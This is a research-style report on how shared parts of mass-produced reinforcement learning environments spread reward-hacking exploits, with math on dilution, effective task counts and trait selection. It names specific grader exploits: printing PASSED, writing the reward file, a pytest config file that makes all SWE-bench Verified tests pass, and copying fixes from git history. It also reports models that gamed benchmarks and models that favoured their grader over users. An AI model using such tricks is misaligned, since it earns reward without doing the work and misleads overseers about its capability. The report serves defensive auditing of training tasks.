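# Shared flaws in mass-produced reinforcement learning environments

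## How training tasks are mass-produced and what they share

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, AI developers have used this method to teach large language models mathematics, programming and, increasingly, office work. One training run can involve more than a hundred million attempts. People couldn't score that many, so the scoring has to be automatic, and developers need so many tasks that they build them in bulk from common parts.

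A defect in one of those common parts is a shared flaw. A model that finds a way to use the defect can reward hack on many tasks, meaning it earns reward without doing the intended work. A particular way of reward hacking is called an exploit.

### One coding task, from instruction to reward

A task consists of an instruction, a working environment in which the model can act, and a grader, which is the code or model that decides the reward. (Many papers call the grader a "verifier".) *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows one such task at every stage of its preparation. The task began as a real change to an open-source project, sepal_ui. The raw record holds a snapshot of the code, the text of the reported issue, the human fix, and the tests that came with the fix. Preparation code then turned the record into a folder in the format of Harbor, an open framework for running such tasks.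 The folder names a container image, which is a stored copy of a small, isolated computer system, and allots it one processor and about 4 GB of memory. The model gets 3,000 seconds to work, and the grader gets another 3,000.

Training on the task starts when the harness, the shared code that runs everything around the model, opens a fresh container from the image. An agent scaffold such as Claude Code or OpenHands then shows the model the instruction, passes its actions (such as opening a file or running a command) to the container, and returns the output. One complete attempt is called a rollout. In Du and colleagues' run with OpenHands, the model took about 47 turns per rollout early in training and 83 late in training. Rollouts lasted about 15 minutes on average, and grading took only 4% of that time.

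When the model stops, the harness copies the tests into the container and runs a test script. For the sepal_ui task, the script resets the test files, adds the tests the model has not seen, runs them, and sends the printed output to a parser. The attempt succeeds if the tests the fix should repair now pass and nothing that worked before has broken. Harbor's *Task Structure* then requires the script to write a number, typically 1 or 0, to a file at a fixed location. The harness reads that file and records the number as the reward, which is the only information the training procedure gets about how good the work was.

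The word "harness" also has other senses in this literature. Du and colleagues use it for the agent scaffold, while Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, uses it for the whole simulated system a model trains in.

### What the reward does to the model

The usual training methods compare attempts at the same task. The policy, meaning the model in training seen as a rule for choosing actions, produces a group of rollouts on one task. Each rollout then gets an "advantage":

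advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + δ)

Here δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of the text and actions in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one.

If only the third of four rollouts in a group passes, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The third rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. These values would be the same if the third rollout had passed by overwriting a file that the grader relied on. If the first rollout had also passed, but with a legitimate repair, the rewards would be 1, 0, 1 and 0. Both passing rollouts would then get an advantage of +1, and training would reinforce the repair and the overwriting equally.

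If all four rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is common. In Du and colleagues' OpenHands run, which used groups of eight, the share of groups with no variation in reward rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the tasks to 51.4% in the last, mostly because the model was solving more of the tasks in all eight attempts.

Because all the tasks train one policy, a trick that earns reward on one task is more likely to appear in attempts at later tasks. If a later task contains the same weak part, the trick earns reward again. OpenAI has reported two exploits that spread through a training run.

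### Why developers need so many tasks

The comparison within groups explains much of the demand for tasks, because a task is useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails, and the model keeps improving. Du and colleagues started with 36,884 candidate tasks and used rule-based filters and test runs to cut them to 21,681. They then kept only the tasks that a screening model solved one, two or three times in four tries, which left 2,699, or about 7% of the original pool. Reflection AI gathered several million tasks and filtered them to nearly one million, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its training run generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks, on the order of a hundred per task if the run spread them evenly.

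A market has grown to meet this demand. Barber and Denain gathered answers for the research group Epoch AI from 18 people at environment startups, newer AI labs and frontier labs. Several interviewees said a task costs $200 to $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. The startup Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during training, so a bad task can waste more money on computing than it cost to buy. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 companies selling environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.

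The interviewees' main operational complaint was that quality is hard to maintain as production grows. One founder told Barber and Denain that this is "the number one bottleneck that people see." Interviewees most consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the quality they wanted in a task, and another founder said that checking for it takes many iterations. Eighteen people is a small sample, and sellers have a reason to stress how hard good tasks are to make, but researchers on the buying side voiced the same worry.

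If a sound grader takes many rounds of repair, it makes sense to reuse it. Ten thousand separately written graders would probably contain more mistakes in total than one well-tested grader used ten thousand times. But any mistake that testing missed is then in all ten thousand tasks, and it may affect more than one company's models. Barber and Denain's sources said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, which gives developers a strong reason to train on tasks that their competitors have also bought.

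### How developers make tasks in bulk

**Mining code repositories.** Public code projects keep a history of pull requests, which are proposed changes, often with tests. A pipeline can restore a project to its state before a change, hide the tests, and ask a model to make the change. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, released 32,079 such tasks from 3,617 repositories in 20 programming languages, and more than 120,000 further tasks with installation instructions and tests.

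The pipeline saves work by using a language model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, to automate setup and by reusing that setup across tasks. The model wrote the base container definition for each programming language and the parsers that turn test output into results. It also worked out an installation and test recipe once per repository, on a single snapshot, and the pipeline reused that recipe for every task from the repository. The additional 120,000 tasks reuse the same recipes.

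*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, extended the method to build 807,693 tasks from over 52,000 repositories. One specially trained model separated the tests from the fixes, built the environments, wrote the grading scripts and checked those scripts for cheating.

A large set of tasks can come from only a few sources. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) uses a training pool of 1,058 tasks, randomly sampled from the open collection R2E-Gym-Lite with the easiest removed. All of them come from ten repositories. The data-analysis library pandas supplies 38% of them, and pandas and numpy together supply more than half.

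A program can generate puzzles by filling a template with new numbers, names and sizes. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers over 100 such generators, covering algebra, logic, graph problems and games, each with code to check the answers. The supply of tasks is practically unlimited, but there are only a hundred or so graders, and all the tasks from one generator depend on the same checking code.

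**Generation by language models.** In Reflection AI's pipeline for command-line tasks, one model writes a task description from web pages or a list of topics. A coding agent then builds the complete task and has up to ten rounds to get it past a set of quality checks. For larger programming tasks, an agent removes a working feature from a repository, and the task is to restore it. The survey post *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* compares ten generation systems and finds that they follow essentially one recipe, in which a model proposes a task, builds it, repairs whatever fails to run, and discards what cannot be solved. The generating models' own tendencies also show up in the graders they write.

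**Contracted authors.** Specialist firms hire programmers, accountants, doctors and lawyers to design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns reward. The 1,700 coding tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) all come from one such firm, Surge AI, whose experts wrote both the instructions and the hidden checks. Contractors may still rely on language models, and one researcher asked Barber and Denain how a buyer can be sure that they are not just using them. Tasks from different firms may also share sandbox frameworks. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic requires its vendors to use specific ones in most domains, to reduce management work.

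### The parts that tasks share

Six kinds of sharing recur across these methods.

| Shared part | What it contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base image | The operating system, language runtime and tools inside the container | Badertdinov and colleagues prepare base images for each language and build many repositories on top of them |
| Harness | Starting the environment, running the grader, recording the reward | Reflection AI's command-line tasks all follow the Harbor format |
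| Grader template | The test script or parser that turns results into a score | One or two parsers serve most repositories in *SWE-rebench V2* |
| Generator | The program or model that writes the tasks | A single model built the tasks in *SWE-Universe* |
| Author group | People with the same training, guidelines and reviewers | Surge AI's experts wrote 1,700 tasks |
| Model judge | A language model used as a grader | Reflection AI has a model compare answers to science questions with reference answers |

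Tasks set in simulated office software also share the software itself. Barber and Denain note that one imitation of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, gives the example of a simulated help desk that rewards the model when a ticket's status changes to "resolved". The model learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem, and this trick works for any customer.

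Tasks can share a grading procedure even when each has its own grading files. Terminal-Bench, an earlier collection of command-line tasks, kept its parsers in the project's central code. Harbor moved parsing into the tasks, so each task now produces its own reward. This makes tasks easier to move between systems but doesn't make their graders independent. In the *LEGO-RL* pool, every converted task has its own copy of one grading procedure from the benchmark SWE-bench, so a mistake in that procedure would be repeated in thousands of separate folders.

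The usual checks for variety don't test for shared flaws. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection AI labelled its command-line tasks by subject matter, by properties such as intent and constraints, and by style of instruction, and removed near-duplicates by comparing text. Two tasks on unrelated subjects, in different styles, could pass all of these checks even if they used the same faulty test script.

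A set of tasks that share a part is a family. Most tasks belong to several families at once, since a task has a base image, a harness and an author whatever else it has. The reach of an exploit is the share of all tasks on which it earns reward:

reach = tasks on which the exploit earns reward / all tasks

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 tasks, 6,000 use a test script copied from one template. The script runs the tests, saves the printed output, and awards a 1 if the word PASSED appears anywhere in it. A model can earn that 1 by having its own program print PASSED and quit. Because the tasks share this flaw, the exploit works whether the task is to repair a website or convert a spreadsheet. It could work on up to 60% of the pool, or less if some of the 6,000 tasks have a second check that blocks it.

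Another task in the same pool asks for a program that sorts a list of names. Its author tested only lower-case names, so a program that puts capitalised names in the wrong place still passes. If no other task has this oversight, it is a task-specific flaw, and the exploit's reach is one task in 10,000, or 0.01%. But if the same author or generating model forgot capital letters in 400 other tasks, the oversight is a shared flaw of the family of tasks from that source, even though no two of them share any code.

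## When variety dilutes flaws and when it does not

Any pool of 10,000 tasks will contain some flaws, however carefully people build it. Flaws that are task-specific and hard to find should do little harm, because each affects so small a part of training that a model gains almost nothing by exploiting it. This reasoning does not apply when tasks share parts, and models of the training process suggest that variety can even help a bad strategy spread.

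### The dilution argument

Suppose that every flaw is task-specific, like the sorting task whose author forgot capital letters. Each flaw then needs its own exploit, and each exploit has a reach of 0.01%. Suppose also that the policy passes a share q of the tasks by doing the intended work, and has learned one exploit, which it uses only where it pays. If the flawed tasks are as hard as the rest,

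average reward = q + reach × (1 − q)

When q is 30%, the exploit raises the average reward from 0.3 to 0.30007. Better debugging that increases the pass rate from 30% to 31% raises it by about 143 times as much.

If the policy tries the exploit on the wrong task, it fails, and training makes the exploit less likely whenever another rollout in the group passes. A general skill such as reading error messages helps on nearly every programming task. The difference grows with the size of the pool. With 100,000 tasks, an exploit specific to one task works on only 0.001% of them, while debugging is as useful as before. A developer who reasons this way can tolerate some bad tasks, because training will mostly teach the intended skills anyway.

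Even the strongest form of the argument doesn't show that narrow exploits disappear. A language model reads the instruction before it acts, so it could learn to do the work on most tasks and cheat on one. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can route different problems to different strategies, whereas earlier studies had described models converging on a single strategy. The strategies in that paper were ways of reasoning that the model had seen in pretraining, not exploits. If exploits behave the same way, a policy could keep many narrow ones alongside its general skills, and dilution would limit reward hacking without ending it.

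The larger weakness is that the argument assumes flaws are independent, so that a flaw in one task is no evidence of a flaw in the next, and an exploit for one won't work on the other. Mass production makes both assumptions less plausible.

### Why ten thousand tasks can count as ten

Take an invented pool of 10,000 tasks in which each task has a 5% chance of being flawed. On average, 500 tasks are flawed. If the flaws are independent, the standard deviation of the flawed share is

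√(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022

or about 0.22 percentage points. The developer can be almost certain that the flawed share lies between 4.3% and 5.7%.

Now suppose that the same 10,000 tasks form ten families of 1,000. Each family uses one test script, and each script has a 5% chance of being bad, in which case all 1,000 tasks are flawed. The average is still 500 flawed tasks. But only ten independent things can now go wrong, so the standard deviation becomes

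√(0.05 × 0.95 / 10) ≈ 0.069

or about 6.9 points. The chance that all ten scripts are sound is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, about 60%. In the other 40% of cases at least a tenth of the pool is corrupt, and in about 9% of cases at least a fifth is. With independent flaws, a pool in which a tenth of the tasks were corrupt would lie some 23 standard deviations above the average. It would never happen.

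Sharing may still be worthwhile, because a developer with ten scripts can test each one far more thoroughly than a developer with 10,000. If that testing cuts the chance of a bad script from 5% to 1%, the average number of flawed tasks falls from 500 to 100. But there is still about a 10% chance that at least a tenth of the pool is flawed, which independent flaws would practically rule out.

Most real families contain both sound and flawed tasks. For example, a bad parser might misread the output of only some test programs. The correlation r between the flaws of two tasks in the same family covers these intermediate cases. It is 0 if a flaw in one task doesn't change the chance of a flaw in the other, and 1 if the two are always flawed or sound together.

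The effect on the pool takes a few lines to derive. Let n be the number of tasks, m the size of each family and p the chance that a task is flawed. Each task contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of flawed tasks. It also has m − 1 relatives, and its covariance with each of them is r × p(1 − p). Tasks in different families have no covariance. Adding everything up gives

variance of the number of flawed tasks = n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

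Dividing by n² turns this into the variance of the flawed share:

variance of the flawed share = p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r] / n

A pool of N fully independent tasks would have a variance of p(1 − p)/N. The two are equal when

N = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

This N is the effective number of tasks: the size of an independent pool whose flawed share would be equally hard to predict. Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview people in clusters, because neighbors tend to give similar answers. For the pool of ten families, it gives these results:

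| Correlation r | Chance that a second task is flawed if a relative is | Effective number of tasks | Standard deviation of the flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10,000 | 0.22 points |
| 0.01 | 6% | 910 | 0.72 points |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 99 | 2.2 points |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 6.9 points |

A correlation of 0.01 between tasks would be very hard to detect in an audit, since a flaw in one task raises the chance that another is flawed from 5% to only about 6%. Yet it cuts the effective number of tasks by nine-tenths, because each task is correlated with 999 others.

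Producing more tasks from the same templates hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.1, expanding each family from 1,000 tasks to 10,000 raises the effective number only from 99.1 to 99.9. Adding ten new families of 1,000 tasks each, with their own scripts, would double the effective number. A shared harness is a harder case because it makes the whole pool one family. The effective number then can't exceed 1/r, so a correlation of just 0.01 from the harness limits a pool of any size to 100 effective tasks.

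Unequal family sizes reduce the effective number of tasks further. When a flaw affects either all of a family or none of it, the effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the families' shares. In the R2E-Gym-Lite training pool, pandas supplies 38% of the 1,058 tasks. For any flaw that affects whole repositories, such as a bad installation recipe, that pool counts as at most about 5.3 tasks.

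A pool has no single effective number, because each shared part has its own families and its own correlation. The effective number also doesn't measure whether flaws are alike. A careless author might leave a different mistake in each of 400 tasks. Those flaws are correlated, which makes the total less predictable, but each mistake may still need its own exploit. The harm from a common exploit has to be calculated separately.

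### What one discovery is worth

Imagine another pool of 10,000 tasks, this time with a flaw in every one. The policy makes eight rollouts per task, and each rollout has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stumbling on an exploit. One pass through the pool contains 80,000 rollouts, so the expected number of discoveries is

10,000 × 8 × 1/100,000 = 0.8

and the chance of at least one is about 55%. These figures are the same whether each task has its own flaw or all the tasks share one. The difference is in what happens after a discovery.

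Suppose one rollout discovers the exploit halfway through the pass, on a task that the other seven rollouts fail. That rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65. Suppose this reinforcement makes the exploit a hundred times as likely wherever it applies, raising its chance to 1 in 1,000 per rollout. If the flaw is task-specific, the exploit can recur only when the same task returns in the next pass. The task's eight rollouts then give 0.008 expected repeats, and training on thousands of other tasks in between may have weakened the effect of the reinforcement. If the flaw is shared, the exploit also works on the 5,000 tasks left in the current pass. Those tasks provide 40,000 rollouts and about 40 expected repeats, and training reinforces each repeat that outscores the rest of its group.

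The gap persists over longer runs. After five passes through the 10,000 tasks, the policy has about a 98% chance of having found a shared exploit, which it can then use to earn reward on every task. If the flaws were task-specific, it would have found about four exploits, each of which works on only one task. At a constant discovery rate, it would need about 8,700 passes to find exploits for half the tasks.

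Larger runs make a shared flaw worse. At this rate, Reflection AI's run, with over 100 million rollouts on nearly a million tasks, would produce about 1,000 discoveries. If each task had its own flaw, the discovered exploits would work on at most 0.1% of the tasks, but if all the tasks shared a flaw, the model would have 1,000 chances to learn an exploit that works on every one. However, an exploit that turns up in thousands of tasks is easier for developers to notice.

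The result in this example depends heavily on the rate of 1 in 100,000, because independence offers little protection against flaws that are easy to find. If each rollout had a 1 in 10 chance of finding its task's own exploit, a group of eight would find it 57% of the time, and the policy could reward hack most of the pool in one pass with thousands of unrelated exploits.

The discovery rate depends partly on the model's starting point, which pretraining and the later stages before reinforcement learning determine. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* focuses on this starting point and illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A model that has read many examples of programs exiting early to pass a test might try that trick in one rollout in 1,000 before any reinforcement. The pool above would then yield 80 uses in the first pass instead of 0.8.

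### How rewarded behavior spreads

The hundredfold jump was an assumption. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact expression for how much more common a behavior becomes in each update. They score every pair of a prompt and a response for some trait. The score s could be 1 if the response uses an exploit and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average score. The weight ω of a response is its probability after the update divided by its probability before. The change in the trait level is then

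ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. The covariance term measures selection. The trait spreads if the update makes responses with the trait more likely. The other term measures changes in the score itself. It matters for traits that researchers measure inside the model, because the meaning of an internal signal can shift during training. It is zero for traits visible in the response, because a response that contains an exploit still contains it after the update.

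When s can only be 0 or 1, the selection term simplifies to

ΔT = T × (average ω of the responses with the trait − 1)

If 1% of rollouts use an exploit, and an update makes those rollouts 1.5 times as likely on average, the exploit's share rises to 1.5%. The next update starts from a higher share, so the same multiplier adds more. A behavior that never occurs can't spread. An exploit's reach limits how far it can spread. If a policy learns to use a task-specific exploit only on its own task, that exploit can make up at most 0.01% of rollouts in a pool of 10,000 tasks, while the exploit that prints PASSED could reach 60%.

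The equation can explain a change only after the fact, because calculating ω requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues checked that it could track real training. In a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, they rewarded only the quality of an action and gave some actions an unrewarded trait that tended to accompany quality. The trait still spread, but it declined when they made it accompany poor quality instead. They call this hitchhiking. A habit such as reading the test script before starting work could spread in the same way, even if it earned no reward itself.

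Their experiment with a language model is closer to the problem of shared flaws. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with a suggested answer. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control run had no suggestions. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

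The researchers measured how much the model relied on suggestions by giving it 512 other questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. They compared how often it chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested that answer with how often it chose the same answer when the prompt suggested another. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Soubki and colleagues found that the Price estimates closely matched the measured change.

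Following the suggestion was a shortcut that took the same form in every question, and it became dominant even in runs where it failed half the time. A shortcut can therefore spread to every question without working on all of them, as long as it gets more reward than the policy's alternatives. On a question with four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is right twice as often as a random guess. Each update used newly sampled questions, so the model can't have learned this by memorizing answers. However, the model was very small, and one that was better at arithmetic would have had less to gain from the shortcut. In the terms of the dilution argument, a 50% reach is a strong incentive when q is 25% and a weak one when q is 95%.

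### Variety can favor strategies that work everywhere

If variety weakens whatever works on only one task, it must favor whatever works on many. That includes the skills developers want, but it could also include a general strategy of working out how to get reward. *Physics of RL*, a post of March 2026 on the forum LessWrong, examines this possibility with a toy model. Its author calls a model a reward-seeker if it habitually reasons about wanting to achieve reward, across a set of environments, and acts accordingly. Each rollout either contains such reasoning or does not. In any one environment,

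expected reward = z × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − z) × (local skill)

where z is the probability of a reward-seeking rollout. The reward-seeking skill is the average reward of those rollouts, and the local skill is the average reward of all the others. The author calls it local because it may consist of rules of thumb that help in one environment and nowhere else.

Three quantities determine what happens:

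- The **skill gap** is the reward-seeking skill minus the local skill. A positive gap means that thinking about reward currently pays.
- **Learnability** is how quickly a skill or tendency improves with training. Each skill also improves faster when more rollouts use it.
- **Transfer** is how much of what the model learns in one environment carries over to another. The toy model allows different amounts of transfer for the two skills and for the tendency to seek reward.

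The expected-reward formula shows why a rare tendency grows slowly at first. Its slope with respect to the log-odds of z is z(1 − z) × skill gap. With a gap of 0.3, the slope is about 0.0003 when one rollout in 1,000 seeks reward and 0.075, or 250 times as large, when half of them do. In a single environment, the local skill may therefore improve and close the gap before reward-seeking becomes common. According to *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win there if it starts with an advantage and the local skill doesn't improve too fast, or if it starts without one but improves quickly enough to overtake the local skill.

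Adding environments favors behavior that transfers between them. Suppose that each of N environments passes a fraction c of its learning to every other one, and that these contributions add up. Learning in each environment is then 1 + (N − 1)c times as fast as it would be alone, or about 11 times as fast with 1,000 environments and 1% transfer. A rule of thumb that doesn't transfer gets no speed-up. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for the reduction in the effective number of tasks, with transfer in place of correlation. Connections between tasks make flaws less independent, but they also speed up the learning of any behavior that transfers.

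The author worked through a case in which reward-seeking starts with an advantage and its reasoning transfers well, while local skills hardly transfer. Reward-seeking dominates after training if the number of environments exceeds a threshold, called the critical diversity. This threshold is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. The relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log graph, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the critical diversity by roughly the same factor. In this model, enough variety can therefore overcome reward-seeking's initial rarity.

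The next simulations let environments differ. Each environment was a point in an abstract space, with more transfer between nearby points, and the number of environments ranged from one to 10,000. Reward-seeking still increased with variety, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than the direct skills. The post adjusted the scale of each simulation to keep the critical diversity in a convenient range, so a developer can't use the results to work out how many environments are too many.

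The author lists several unrealistic assumptions: a rollout can't be partly reward-seeking, transfers add up linearly, and getting better at the task directly does nothing to improve the reward-seeking skill. In practice, a model that can program well would presumably also be better at earning reward on purpose, and the author thinks relaxing this last assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach. The claim that reward-seeking always helps also requires a capable model, a reward that the model can work out, and no penalty for long reasoning. None of the quantities comes from a real training run. The post proposes measuring them in small language models built for the purpose, because the author considers it hopeless to isolate the assumptions in existing runs.

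Commenters on *Physics of RL* raised further objections. One wanted the model to include a penalty for acquiring skills. If a reward-seeker still has to learn each task's local skill, thinking about reward is extra work, and training should not favor reward-seeking. If one reward-seeking skill could replace many local ones, a penalty would favor it even more strongly. Another commenter, who liked the model, suggested that drives specific to a situation might make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn than a general concern with reward would.

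The objection most relevant to dilution concerns the word "local". The commenter who raised the question of cost pointed out that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, probably generalizes well too. Debugging is similar. In a pool of varied programming tasks, legitimate skill may transfer as well as any bad strategy. Which one training favors then depends on the skill gap, and a shared flaw widens that gap by letting the bad strategy earn reward on many tasks at once. On this reading, the toy model and the dilution argument are compatible: variety favors good general skills when the pool's shared parts are sound, but can favor bad general strategies when they are flawed.

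On December 3, 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can act on the cause of an unwanted trait. The researchers tested it across reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with compute held fixed, favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

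A developer with enough compute for 80,000 rollouts could run 8,000 on each of ten tasks or eight on each of 10,000 tasks. A trick that works on only one task gets 8,000 chances to appear and improve in the small pool but eight in the large one, while a strategy that works on every task gets 80,000 in either. When total compute is fixed, variety therefore reduces practice of narrow behavior but not of general behavior, whether the general behavior is careful debugging or printing PASSED.

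### A widespread exploit and a habit of looking for exploits

A policy could learn by accident to print PASSED and repeat it as a fixed routine, without any thought about reward. That routine would earn nothing on a task with a better script. A habit of looking for exploits is more flexible. A policy with this habit might read whatever grading files it can find, work out what they check, and do the least that satisfies them. Because such a policy can exploit flaws that have nothing in common, the habit can earn reward on many tasks even when each exploit works on only a few.

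Suppose a policy legitimately passes 30% of 10,000 tasks, and 5% of the tasks have independent flaws. If the policy searches for flaws, finds half of them and otherwise does the work, its average reward rises by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 1.75 points. That is 250 times the gain from an exploit that works on only one task, but an exploit that works on 60% of tasks would add 42 points at the same pass rate. Time spent searching could easily cancel a gain of 1.75 points, so training on a mostly sound pool would only weakly favor searching for flaws.

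A shared flaw might weaken the protection that dilution gives against unrelated flaws. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, restates the toy model in terms of actions and the motivations behind them. When a behavior earns a high reward, the model gets better at it, and training also reinforces the motivation that produced it at the expense of other possible motivations. Both effects carry over to similar tasks. If a policy finds the PASSED trick while reasoning about how to satisfy the grader, training may strengthen that reasoning along with the trick. The policy could then search for flaws in other tasks, and a task-specific flaw that a rollout once had a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting might become easy to find.

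Correcting the script would stop the PASSED trick on every task that uses it, but a model that has learned to study graders could keep doing so and find the next weakness. Puria also advises humility about how well anyone can currently predict the effect of interventions aimed at a model's motivations.

It is unclear how often models develop the general habit. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment that used synthetic documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of reinforcement learning, that their grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as their users, wanted something else. Later versions sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, and did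 not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so this doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it does show that a model can go through such training without a detectable shift toward pleasing the grader.

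## Finding flaws in shared graders and working environments

To judge how far a flaw could spread, a developer needs to know which tasks share parts and where those parts accept something the model could have altered. Most public evidence about where to look comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for measuring models. In 2026, several developers reported some of the same flaws in training tasks.

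### An inventory of what tasks share

An inventory is a table with one row per task. Each row should identify at least four parts:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Harness | The exact version, plus any settings that differ from the defaults |
| Base image | The fingerprint of the stored image, its build date, and the version of the script that built it |
| Grader template | The versions of the test script and the parser, even if each task has its own copy |
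| Source | The repository, generating model or author group behind the task |

The entry for the base image needs this much detail because two images with the same name can differ. Epoch AI explains that SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects, provides scripts that generate build instructions for each task's image, and someone then has to build the images. If the maintainers later correct a script, every image built from the old version keeps the flaw. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* provides a usable record by stating which version of SWE-bench its images are based on and specifying that containers have no network access and no project history from after the bug report.

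Copied graders are harder to track, since a copy has no link to its original. One way to group them is to remove task names and file paths from the scripts and compare what is left.

Sorting the table by any column shows the families, and an exploit that depends on one part can work on at most the tasks in that part's family. Some exploits depend on two parts. Suppose that 7,000 of 10,000 tasks use a harness that lets the model write to the reward file, and 6,000 use a test script that sometimes stops before writing a reward. Based on those totals alone, an exploit that needs both could work on anywhere from 3,000 to 6,000 tasks. A table with a row for each task shows how many tasks use both.

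### Where the grader trusts the model

In computer security, a program trusts an input if it acts on the input without checking its source. The inventory should list every point where grading trusts something the model can change, and whatever is supposed to prevent interference there.

The points where a model could interfere with grading are easiest to find by working backwards from the reward. In the sepal_ui task, the model might have been able to write the reward file before the test script did. The parser reads printed output, which any code that runs during the tests can produce, including the model's own. The tests also need a Python interpreter and a test runner inside the container, and a model with administrator rights could have replaced either one. Whether any of this is a real flaw depends on details such as file permissions.

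The developer also has to check what the model can read. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model in many environments, describes leaked reference answers as the most widespread problem. It found 60 environments that returned some form of the reference to the model, usually through feedback text, error messages, or tool results that still had their metadata attached. After every failed submission, the environment for SWE-rebench V2 listed the name and result of each hidden test.

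*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions that can guide this search. For one item, the reviewer goes through each input the scoring code reads and considers what would happen if the model controlled it. For another, the reviewer runs an agent that gives only empty responses. Any task that gives this agent a score above zero has a flaw in its grading logic. This test takes little enough compute to run on every task in a pool, but it can't detect flaws that a model can exploit only by acting.

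### Test results from a container the model has changed

SWE-bench shows that a grader can protect its tests and still rely on something unreliable. The model receives a project and a bug report, and submits a patch, a set of changes to the project's files. Grading then works as in the sepal_ui task, with the tests running in a container that holds the patched project.

The harness restores a known set of test files before running them, so a model gains nothing by editing those tests. But it doesn't remove new files that the patch adds. Pytest, the usual test runner for Python, automatically loads certain configuration files, which can change how it reports results. Wang and colleagues showed that a patch containing one such file, nine lines long, could make every test appear to pass without fixing the bug.

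The harness relied on the test report as independent evidence about the patch, even though the patch could alter the program that produced the report. SWE-bench Verified is a human-reviewed subset of SWE-bench with 500 tasks. The harness handles them all in the same way, so Wang and colleagues could use the same patch for every task. They confirmed that all 500 passed.

Instructing a model not to edit tests, as Epoch AI does in its prompt, doesn't close this gap, because the model could comply and still change the results.

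### Fixes left in the version history

Software projects use version-control systems such as Git to store successive states of their code, called commits. A task based on a real bug starts from a commit made before the fix. If the container holds the project's full history, it also contains the fix as a later commit. Returning to the old commit changes only the visible files, but task builders who leave the fix in the history are assuming that doing so also hides everything that came later.

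*Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports that its training images included commits made after the task's starting point. The main branch was typically thousands of commits ahead, and one ordinary command was enough to find the fix. Blocking network access didn't help, because the history was already inside the container.

In September 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified reported that models were exploiting the same kind of leak. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents searching a codebase's history and finding information about its future state. The benchmark's maintainers already had code that they believed hid this information, but it didn't fully work. They thought the problem had gone unnoticed partly because only recent models seemed to exploit it. They then removed future history from the images, and did further cleanup in early 2026.

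On January 1, 2026, IQuestLab, the AI research division of a Chinese hedge fund, released the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 and claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026) reports that the evaluation had still used outdated environment images, which let the model access future commits. IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%.

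According to Wang and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers, about 100 of 407, by copying fixes from the history. But the corrected score is only 26 tasks lower, apparently because the model could solve most of those tasks without copying.

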